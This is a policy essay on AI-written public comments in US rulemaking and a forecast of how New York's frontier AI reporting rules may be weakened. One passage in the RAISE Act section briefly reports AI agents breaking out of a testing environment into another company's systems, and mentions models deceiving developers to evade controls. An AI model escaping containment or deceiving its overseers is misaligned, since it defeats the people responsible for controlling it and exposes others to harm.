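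CiviClick denies sending any email without consent or using AI in this campaign, although it offers clients AI tools. It says these tools ask a real person a few questions, such as how a tax increase would affect their budget, and write an email based on the answers. The agency examined the emails' language and technical data but didn't conclude that AI had written them, according to Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI*. The Los Angeles Times had said it wasn't clear how the campaign had used AI.

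Later accounts omitted this uncertainty. By June 2026, a coalition of California local governments was telling legislators that a consultant had used AI tools to generate the 20,000 emails. If Clevinger is right, the worst problem in Los Angeles may have been false attribution, as with the millions of fake net neutrality comments in 2017. That problem would have been just as serious if a person had written the emails.

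### Did the emails decide the vote?

The board rejected the rules by seven votes to five. Two switched votes would have passed them, so even a modest influence could have mattered. People inside the agency told the Los Angeles Times that the emails almost certainly influenced the decision, because the board usually gets only a handful of comments on an item. Klink said in a sponsored article that CiviClick's platform had "made the ultimate difference", though both he and CiviClick had a commercial reason to say so. The agency's spokeswoman wouldn't comment on whether the emails influenced the vote.

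The board members were under a lot of other pressure. Klink counted almost 40 local governments and almost 100 business and community groups among the opponents. The gas utility and its allies had helped recruit local officials. According to LAist, industry groups sent these officials prewritten opposition letters. The area's top federal prosecutor threatened to sue if the board adopted the rules, and a federal appeals court had already struck down Berkeley's ban on gas in new buildings. About 250 people took part in the meeting, many of them worried about the cost.

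The board received more than 30,000 written comments, according to Food Manufacturing's *Southern California Air Regulators Reject Rules to Phase Out Gas Furnaces*. If that figure includes CiviClick's emails, around 10,000 came from elsewhere, which would still have been extraordinary for this board. After the defeat, members voted 7–4 to consider less strict options, citing costs and strain on the electricity grid (Floodlight's *California board hits pause on plan to phase out gas appliances*). The emails may have made members more confident that voters shared those worries. But the threat of a federal lawsuit could have stopped the rules even without the emails, and no board member appears to have said publicly that the emails changed their vote.

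### The Bay Area emails

A smaller case near San Francisco offers better evidence that emails were sent under people's names without their consent. In 2023, the Bay Area Air District adopted a rule that would have required new home water heaters to emit no nitrogen oxides from 2027, which in practice favours electric models. In 2025, a campaign that used Speak4, another platform that advertises AI, sent the district emails opposing its rules. Sierra Club (2026) says an industry group called the Common Sense Coalition ran the campaign with the backing of the Bay Area Council, a business association whose members include Chevron. The San Francisco Chronicle found ten people who said they had never sent the emails that carried their names, including one who said the email was "forged."

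Green (2026), in *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI*, puts the number of emails at 85 or more and treats none of them as coming from residents, which the ten denials don't establish. Green also found that Chevron gave the Council about $150,000 in the second quarter of 2026, and the Council didn't explain what the money was for. The payment came after the emails, so it can't be what originally paid for them, though the Council was still campaigning against the rules at the time.

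On 4 November 2026, the district delayed the water-heater requirement to January 2028 and exempted low-income owners and homes where installation would be especially difficult (Bay Area Air District's *Building Appliances*). Its executive officer said the district had responded to what homeowners told it about costs and logistics. It would probably have softened the rule even without the forged emails, because it had published its own research on costs and difficult installations in December 2024, and its staff were already proposing more flexibility in April 2025.

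### When text becomes cheap and varied

Whoever wrote the California emails, language models remove one of agencies' main protections against mass comment campaigns, the similarity between copies of a form letter. MinHash, which Spangher and colleagues used to group comments, breaks each text into short overlapping pieces and estimates how many pieces two texts share. It will put 50,000 copies of a letter into one group, even if some senders added a sentence.

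Suppose a campaign against an AI incident-reporting rule asks a model for 5,000 letters. One calls the rule a death sentence for start-ups. Another, supposedly from a founder in Ohio, describes laying off an engineer to pay for a compliance officer. They make the same argument but share almost no wording, so MinHash would treat them as unrelated. Software can still group comments by meaning, as Spangher and colleagues do when they match individual claims to provisions, but this takes more computing and makes different mistakes. For example, it might merge the founder's letter with the rest and lose the claim about the layoff, which is the one detail worth checking.

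The founder's letter also looks substantive. An agency has to answer each significant point only once, however many people make it, so 5,000 versions of one argument add little to its legal burden. The burden grows if the letters make different points. A model could produce 500 letters from supposed small developers, each with its own estimate of what a report would cost and its own reason why the agency's figure is too low. Staff would have to work out whether the companies exist and the figures are real, or else answer invented evidence.

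AI-written comments could be especially useful to opponents who plan to sue. One poorly answered objection can be enough to get a rule suspended, as happened with the EPA's ozone plan, and the cost of writing objections used to limit how many a firm would file. The FCC could ignore the fake comments on net neutrality because they mostly just took a side, but an agency can't safely ignore a fake comment that challenges its cost estimate.

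### How model-written comments differ from real ones

Language models don't yet seem to make the same claims as real commenters, although they are good at sounding like them. To test this, Spangher and colleagues built a benchmark called DOCKETBench from 558 of the dockets in their collection, with 13,824 comments from people and organisations. They asked language models to comment on each proposed rule, then used other models to extract the claims from each comment and judge whether a real commenter on that rule had made the same claim. They did the same for ways of arguing, such as appealing to what Congress intended, and for features of style, such as citing market trends.

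Without extra help, between 18% and 30% of the models' claims matched a real commenter's claim. The match rates for arguments and style were higher, from 65% to 82%. The models usually raised subjects that people cared about, but more than half of their claims made points about those subjects that no real commenter had made. The models also touched on 78% to 99% of a rule's provisions, while the human commenters together touched on 46%.

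A low match isn't necessarily a fault, since an agency may need a point that everyone else missed. But the models' comments were also less specific and cited less evidence. The table compares the claims of one model, GPT-5 mini, with those of human commenters.

| Share of claims that | GPT-5 mini | Human commenters |
|---|---|---|
| Recommend modifying the proposal | 85.9% | 43.8% |
| Make a procedural argument | 60.3% | 15.7% |
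| Appeal to values | 4.5% | 26.6% |
| Draw on personal experience | 0.8% | 5.8% |

Only 5.1% of the models' claims opposed a rule, compared with 30.4% of human claims. When a model and a real commenter addressed the same issue, most models agreed most often with government bodies or industry, and least often with labour unions. Llama 3.3 70B agreed with government bodies 47% of the time and with unions 26%, but the gap was much narrower for GPT-5, at 68% for industry and 61% for unions. This is partly because three quarters of the unions' claims were about safety, compared with 6% of the models' claims. Other human commenters also agreed with unions less than with most groups, so the models amplified an existing pattern.

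Spangher and colleagues tried several ways to close the gap. They told the models to write as a union or a company, showed them real comments, and let them search facts taken from other dockets. None of these raised the share of matching claims by much. When the models wrote from several points of view, they covered more of what people had said, but mostly because they made three to six times as many claims.

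They tested GPT-4o mini, GPT-5 mini, GPT-5 and two versions of Llama, with the GPT-5 models on a low reasoning setting. Much stronger models now exist and may be more specific. They also didn't tell the models which side to take. A lobbyist would tell a model to oppose the rule and supply the facts, so the 5.1% figure is no reason to expect mild campaigns. The figure is more relevant to someone who asks a model, in good faith, what is wrong with a proposed AI safety rule. That person would probably have gotten suggestions for clearer procedures from these models, where a union might have said that the rule left workers in danger.

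### Agencies that read comments with AI

At least seven federal agencies report using AI themselves to help analyse comments, according to Spangher and colleagues. Cary Coglianese, who studies regulation at the University of Pennsylvania, recalls that contractors used to photocopy comments, cut them up and sort the pieces by subject. Government Executive's *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* reports his view that software now does this quickly and rather effectively. For a docket with 100,000 comments, software could easily do a better job of sorting than tired staff in a hurry.

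In 2025 the U.S. DOGE Service, a cost-cutting office set up by President Trump, proposed going much further by using AI to help rescind half of all federal regulations. Its plan allowed 12 minutes for a person to review each AI-generated proposal to cut a rule, and a hundredth of a second per comment. Ascher and Lewis argue in *Toward Minimum Administrative Law Standards for Agency Usage of AI* that such a process would probably break the law. A federal appeals court has said that officials may fail in their duty to consider comments if they rely on "severely skewed" staff summaries. A model's summary could also be skewed if the model overlooked part of a long attachment or an official's prompt encouraged it to dismiss critics.

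Ascher and Lewis also think that an agency must explain how it chose and prompted an AI model and why it trusts the results, as agencies already must when they base a rule on a mathematical model. Their analysis, which they call provisional, is strongest against officials who approve the AI model's output without reading it. The EPA says people will supervise its system for sorting comments, and a supervised system would be much easier to defend.

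Commenters may not be able to tell when this goes wrong. Jonathan Walter of the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, a coalition of advocacy groups, fears that officials could tell a model to discard any comment that mentions race or gender. A contractor sorting comments by hand could do the same, but a model could do it to every comment in an afternoon, with nobody else there to see it. Agencies could reduce the risk by publishing their prompts and having staff check a random sample of the comments that the software set aside.

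Rules on AI raise an extra difficulty because the company that supplies the model may be bound by the rule or compete with a company that would be. J.B. Branch of Public Citizen has worried that Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's AI company, could give officials biased output. DOCKETBench gives some reason for concern, since most of the models it tested leaned towards government and industry, but it tested how models write comments, not how they summarise them. An agency could test for bias in summaries by running the same comments through models from two rival developers and comparing the results.

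### Identity checks, disclosure and new laws

The South Coast agency is considering a secure comment portal and a check that each commenter is human. The Bay Area district has already introduced its own comment tool. Such checks could stop one address from sending messages under many names, but they also discourage real people. Kelly Hickler, a planner interviewed by Planning Magazine, warns that commenters may fear a leak of their personal data and suggests asking for something small, such as a postcode. However, a company with half a million people in its database presumably has their postcodes too. Requiring the named person to answer a confirmation message before the comment counts would be harder to get around.

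In Congress, Representative Clay Higgins introduced the Comment Integrity and Management Act, H.R. 9643, in July 2026. It would require federal agencies to verify "to the greatest extent possible" that a human submitted each electronic comment, and to label comments that belong to a mass campaign. Agencies would also have to publish a policy on how they treat computer-generated comments, and Congress's audit office would report on how common such comments are. As introduced, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Comment Integrity and Management Act* (2026) let agencies post one sample of a mass comment with a count of the copies. The committee chairman's substitute, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9643* (2026), dropped that option. This is probably an improvement, because people can't discover a forged comment in their name if the agency doesn't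 post it.

The House oversight committee voted 24–19 on 22 July to send an amended bill to the full House, the latest step listed in LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2026). The vote split entirely by party, with Republicans in favour, according to Legis1. Higgins said changes to the bill had addressed the minority's concerns and that "no one should oppose this bill" (House Oversight Committee, *Markup Wrap Up*, 2026).

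The bill wouldn't have applied in Los Angeles or the Bay Area, because it covers only federal agencies. It also focuses on whether a human submitted the comment, when the more important question is whether the person named on it agreed to it. A campaign firm's employee could paste in a stranger's name and still meet the test of being human. The bill handles varied wording sensibly by defining a mass comment as one of many that are identical or "substantively identical", but agencies would still need software good enough to recognise these.

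California has gone further with SB 1159, which passed the legislature without a single vote against (LegiScan's *CA SB1159* (2026)) and became law on 30 September 2026. Under the law, AI systems don't count as a "person" in statutes that let people request public records and take part in public meetings (GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026)). That would help against software that files comments or requests on its own behalf, but it does little about a company that sends emails in people's names, since a company already counts as a person in several of these statutes.

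The bill's June version also let agencies use detection tools that another state law requires AI developers to provide. But the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1159* (2026), an analysis written for legislators, describes those tools as detecting AI-made audio, images and video, so they would be useless against an email. The committee's staff proposed two amendments that seem more useful. One would make it unlawful to falsely claim that a person had taken part, and the other would protect people's right to use AI when they take part themselves. The civil liberties groups Oakland Privacy and the First Amendment Coalition opposed the bill because they thought it put up barriers without doing much about fraud.

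None of these measures would require a campaign to disclose who is paying for it, though that might be the most useful disclosure. Board members in Los Angeles could have judged the emails better if each had named its sponsor, regardless of what software produced the text.

### Commenters who need the help

A rule against AI-written comments would also shut out people with something useful to say. According to the committee's analysis, AI tools may be especially valuable to people with disabilities. They could also help anyone who can't afford a lawyer. Carpenter and colleagues found that technical language accounted for nearly all of richer companies' advantage in financial rulemaking, and a language model can supply that language almost free.

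A nurse whose hospital uses software to predict sepsis might know that it gave 30 false alarms last week and that colleagues have started to ignore it, but might never have read a federal rule. The nurse could use a language model to find the provision on reporting a tool's accuracy, learn that it doesn't cover false alarms, and draft a request for a specific change based on that experience. The agency would learn something that the vendor might not have volunteered. Without the nurse's facts, the model would probably have produced the generic procedural comment that DOCKETBench often found.

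The same tools can still create work for officials when the commenters are real people. A British couple built a service called Objector after spending hundreds of hours fighting a planning application near their home. It scans an application, ranks the possible grounds for objection, and writes letters and speeches. Experts warned The Guardian that such services could bring the planning system to a halt. Some of the objections will be sound, and residents who could afford a planning lawyer were always able to make them.

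Wealthy commenters will also use these models, and they can combine them with data that nobody else has. A frontier developer could give a model its internal incident logs and get a detailed attack on a reporting rule within an hour. The nurse's comment will be better with a model's help, but the developer's may improve more. Ordinary commenters are most certain to gain when they have facts of their own and would otherwise have sent nothing. An agency that wants those facts should accept comments written with a model's help and concentrate on checking that the person named on the comment exists, approved it, and can answer a question about its contents.

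## A worked forecast for New York's frontier AI rules

New York will probably be the next place where developers comment on binding rules for frontier AI. Its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and lets a new state office write rules for frontier developers. The office doesn't appear to have proposed any by early December 2026, so we can still use evidence from earlier cases to forecast the outcome.

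Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that lawmakers amend it, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The amendments of March 2026 replaced the whole text and brought most of it into line with California's frontier AI law. The two laws now require identical safety frameworks and transparency reports (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*). New York still gives developers less time to report a serious incident, 72 hours compared with California's 15 days (Wiley, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

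### What the Act fixes and what it leaves open

The table is based on the amended text published by the New York State Senate.

| Subject | Fixed by the Act | Left to the office |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with extra duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Very little |
| Incident reports | 72 hours to tell the office, and 24 hours to tell a suitable authority if lives are at risk | Follow-up reports and other additional information |
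| Safety frameworks | Large developers publish them and review them yearly | Whether to send them to the office as well |
| Risks from internal use | A summary from large developers every three months | Agreeing to a different schedule |
| Registration | Large developers renew it every two years and name their main owners | The form, and any further information |
| Penalties for large developers | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for each later violation | Only fines for registration failures |

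The office, DIGIT (Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust), is part of the state's Department of Financial Services. It may adopt rules to implement the Act "as needed", and it "may consider" additional reporting or publication requirements if it decides they would help safety and transparency. That wording is broad but a little odd, and a company's lawyers could argue it gives the office less power than it seems to.

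DIGIT can also let developers follow a federal incident-reporting standard instead of New York's, as Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models* explains. The federal standard must be substantially equivalent or stricter, and developers that use it must send DIGIT copies of their reports. Companies may push for a broad reading of "substantially equivalent", but the forecast leaves this out because it depends mostly on the federal government.

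The Act defines a critical safety incident narrowly. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts only if someone is hurt or killed. The other qualifying incidents are harm on a catastrophic scale and a model deceiving its developer to get around its controls in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe. In July 2026, AI agents broke out of OpenAI's internal testing environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. A similar break-in would probably be reportable only as deception, and the company could dispute even that. DIGIT can't rewrite the definition, but it could use its power over additional reports to ask developers about near misses.

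### When a draft might appear

EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reported on 18 November that DIGIT had opened its registration portal and that the attorney general was hiring an enforcement team. It didn't mention a proposed rule.

The department's recent rules on "buy now, pay later" loans give a rough idea of its pace. The legislature passed the loan law in May 2025. The department asked for information that July, released an early draft in February 2026 and formally proposed the rules on 15 July 2026, about 14 months after the law passed (Cooley's *NYDFS Proposes Rules to Enact Buy Now, Pay Later Statute* (2026)). The formal comment period was to last 60 days. At the same pace, DIGIT would propose its rules in late May 2027, 14 months after the RAISE Act amendments. It may be slower, because the loan law couldn't take effect without rules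 and the RAISE Act can.

New York accepted comments on the early draft of the loan rules for only eleven days, from 23 February to 5 March, according to PYMNTS's *New York Seeks Public Comment on Proposed BNPL Regulations*. If DIGIT does the same, companies with lawyers who already know the subject will have a large advantage. Anyone checking the forecast should compare the final rule with the earliest published draft, because important changes could come before the formal proposal.

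DIGIT might also decide to wait. StateScoop's *New York's RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) describes a bill, introduced in late October, that would require state-licensed examiners to assess developers' safety practices and let DIGIT limit the computing power those developers use. The federal government could also interfere. Spangler's *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (2026) reports that President Trump's order of December 2025 created a task force to challenge state AI laws.

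A reasonable guess is a 50% chance that DIGIT proposes new reporting duties by the end of 2027 and, if it does, a 75% chance that it finishes the rule by the end of 2028. That gives about a 38% chance of a final rule by then, so more likely than not there will be no final rule to check.

### How similar requirements fared elsewhere

The table compares drafts with later texts in four earlier cases. The Colorado column covers the August and October drafts because the state doesn't appear to have adopted final rules yet.

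| Requirement | US health-software rule | California | Colorado | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definitions and thresholds | Looser: fewer tools covered | Looser: software excluded if a person really reviews its output | Looser: the weaker of two standards | Looser: four fixed risks instead of six |
| Deadlines | None comparable | Looser: more time to hand over a full assessment | Stricter: a new 15-day limit for saying who holds data | Mixed: fixed limits for incidents, more time for model reports |
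| Disclosure content | Mixed: more facts about each tool, less paperwork on risk | Looser: basic facts instead of shortened assessments | Held, and stricter in places | Looser: public summaries only where necessary |
| Outside evaluation | Not proposed | Not proposed | Not proposed | Held, after a weaker second draft |
| Start dates | Held | Later for some duties | Held, set by statute | Held, set by statute |

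Definitions became narrower every time. A narrower definition can free a company from every duty that depends on it, so companies have good reason to concentrate on definitions, and regulators can present the change as a clarification. Disclosure requirements changed less consistently. The EU's drafters cut what companies had to publish but still required them to send their full frameworks to the regulator.

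Laplace's rule of succession can turn these counts into starting probabilities. It adds two imaginary cases, one in which the requirement was weakened and one in which it wasn't, so that four out of four doesn't become 100% on so few cases. For definitions, it gives (4 + 1) ÷ (4 + 2), or 83%.

Mixed results count as half. Deadlines score 1.5 out of 3, which gives 50%, and disclosure content scores 2.5 out of 4, which gives 58%. Outside evaluation has only one case, in which the requirement held, so its starting figure is 33%. For start dates, only the two cases in which the regulator could choose the date are informative. One date held and the other moved, which gives 50%.

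### A hypothetical draft and the forecast

The following draft is invented. It stays roughly within DIGIT's powers and borrows some details from the EU code and the department's loan rules.

1. A developer has a "reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred, which starts the 72 hours, as soon as anyone on its safety or security staff believes it.
2. Developers must also report near misses, including any loss of control of a model that injured nobody.
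3. A full report is due within 30 days of the first report.
4. The full report must explain the causes and identify the safeguards that failed.
5. Large developers must send DIGIT their complete frameworks within five business days of any change.
6. Large developers must attach outside evaluators' findings to their quarterly summaries.
7. These duties begin 180 days after DIGIT adopts the rule.

A clause counts as weakened if the final version lets at least some developers report less, report later or not report at all. The forecast assumes that DIGIT publishes this draft and finishes the rule. The adjustments are judgements and are given in percentage points.

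| Clause | Starting figure | Adjustment | Chance of weakening |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Start of the 72 hours | 83% | −13 | 70% |
| 2. Near misses | 83% | −3 | 80% |
| 3. Deadline for the full report | 50% | +10 | 60% |
| 4. Content of the full report | 58% | −8 | 50% |
| 5. Complete frameworks | 58% | −28 | 30% |
| 6. Outside evaluators' findings | 33% | +12 | 45% |
| 7. Start date | 50% | −10 | 40% |

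The 72-hour limit itself will almost certainly not change, because only the legislature can change it. Companies can still gain time by arguing about when the 72 hours begin. An obvious compromise on clause 1 would start them only when a senior safety manager believes there has been an incident. The estimate is below the starting figure because much less depends on this definition than on those in the earlier cases, which mostly decided whether a duty applied at all.

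Near-miss reporting is the most vulnerable part of the draft. The EU's drafters first required companies to have a process for reporting near misses, then only encouraged it in the next draft. In New York, companies could also argue that the legislature deliberately limited loss-of-control incidents to cases in which someone was hurt. The federal health-software office and California's privacy agency both narrowed their rules while denying that the law required it, so DIGIT might do the same. The incidents of 2026 give DIGIT a better argument for refusing to narrow its rule than it would have had a year ago, but probably not a good enough one.

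On clause 3, companies can point to the EU code, which allows 60 days after they have dealt with the incident. Clause 4 is somewhat safer because the Act exempts incident reports from public-records requests, which weakens the argument about trade secrets. But DIGIT may pass reports to other government bodies, and *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes sharing them between states through a platform that financial regulators already use. Companies may be less willing to say exactly which safeguard failed if regulators in other states would also see the report.

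Clause 5 should be the hardest to weaken. The Act specifically mentions sending frameworks to DIGIT, and several leading developers have already promised to send theirs to the EU's AI Office.

There is much less evidence on clause 6. The EU requirement for outside evaluation survived, but that is only one case. DIGIT might also worry that developers would hire fewer evaluators if they had to hand over the findings.

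The start date in clause 7 follows the loan rules, which take effect 180 days after adoption (Consumer Finance Monitor's *New York publishes buy now pay later rules*, 2026). That is already fairly generous, but companies will probably ask for more time, as business groups did at Colorado's hearing, according to Law360.

The seven chances add up to 3.75, so the forecast is that DIGIT would weaken three or four of the seven clauses. If the decisions were independent, there would be an 89% chance that it would weaken between two and five. But the same officials will make all seven decisions under the same political pressure, which makes extreme results more likely, so 80% is a safer estimate.

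The forecast for near misses looks worse once the earlier steps are included. If there is a 40% chance that a proposal with new reporting duties would cover near misses, the chance that New York finishes a rule by the end of 2028 with an undiluted near-miss requirement is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.75 × 0.2, or 3%. In this calculation, the chance that DIGIT proposes the requirement (0.5 × 0.4) and the chance that the requirement survives the comments (0.2) matter equally.

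### If conditions change

**Industry is split.** Developers that already send regulators their frameworks and use outside evaluators would lose little under clauses 4 to 6, and might want their competitors to face the same duties. If some of them said so in their comments, DIGIT could use their evidence to answer the others. Lowering the probability that each of those three clauses is weakened by 15 percentage points reduces the expected number of weakened clauses from 3.75 to 3.3. The probabilities for clauses 1 and 2 stay the same, because companies that disagree about regulation can still all benefit from a narrower duty to report.

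**If the draft tracks California's law,** DIGIT would probably leave out clauses 2 to 6. It would still need to explain when the 72 hours begin and when the rule takes effect. The expected number of weakened clauses would fall to 1.1 (0.7 + 0.4), but the rule would require less than a weakened version of the longer draft. Companies could get this result by persuading DIGIT before it publishes anything.

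**Thousands of AI-written comments** should barely affect the text if they only say that the rule is good or bad. DIGIT reports to the head of the department, so a campaign would have no divided board to influence, unlike in Los Angeles. Comments that make many different claims about costs could do more. They might raise the chances of a later reporting deadline and a later start date by 5 percentage points each, which would raise the expected number of weakened clauses only to 3.85.

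Delay is a bigger risk. Governor Hochul announced DIGIT's first full-time hire, deputy director Marc Gilman, only in September 2026, and a small staff might need months to check whether hundreds of supposed start-ups exist. If this delay lowered the chance of finishing the rule by the end of 2028 from 75% to 65%, the overall chance of a final rule would fall from about 38% to 33%.

### Where the forecast is weakest

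Four cases are very few, and they aren't independent. Some trade associations and advocacy groups commented in more than one, and California's regulators looked to Colorado's law when they narrowed their definition. The four also attracted attention because people fought over them. Rules that passed quietly with few changes are missing, so the starting figures may be too high. The EU code is also voluntary, so companies could threaten not to sign it, an option they won't have in New York.

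Reasonable people could also code the cases differently. Someone who thinks the EU's fixed incident deadlines matter much more than the extra time for model reports would count the EU case as stricter. Deadlines would then score 1 out of 3, and the starting figure for deadlines would fall from 50% to 40%. Most of the adjustments could also be wrong by at least 10 percentage points.

The department may be tougher than the regulators in the earlier cases. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that the department has been a leader in cybersecurity regulation for almost a decade. It is used to companies complaining about reporting duties, though most of those companies were presumably banks and insurers whose business it understood well.

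Developers' public support for regulation makes their behaviour harder to predict. Spangler reports that in September 2026 executives of several major AI companies called for an industry-wide slowdown. Those companies might find it embarrassing to oppose a near-miss requirement a year later. Or they could support the rule in public while their trade association asks for the narrower definition.

The result also depends on the invented draft, because a stricter draft gives DIGIT more to concede. The forecast covers only changes to the text, not who or what causes them.

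### What would prove it wrong

The real draft will differ from the invented one, so anyone testing the forecast should match its clauses to the same types of requirement before the comments arrive. These results would count against it:

- **Definitions hold.** If DIGIT keeps both the strict starting point for the 72 hours and the near-miss requirement, the central prediction has failed. The forecast gives that about a 6% chance if the two decisions are independent.
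- **Almost nothing weakens, or almost everything does.** With seven comparable clauses, fewer than two or more than five weakened clauses would suggest that the earlier cases are a poor guide to New York.
- **The wrong clauses move.** If DIGIT drops the duty to send it complete frameworks but keeps near-miss reporting, the ranking is wrong even if the total is right.
- **Comments make the rule stricter overall.** The forecast allows for an occasional tougher deadline, but not for a final rule that is clearly more demanding than the draft.

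A proposal in January or February 2027 would also show that the loan rules were a bad guide to timing. If DIGIT has proposed nothing by the end of 2027, the clause predictions will remain untested.
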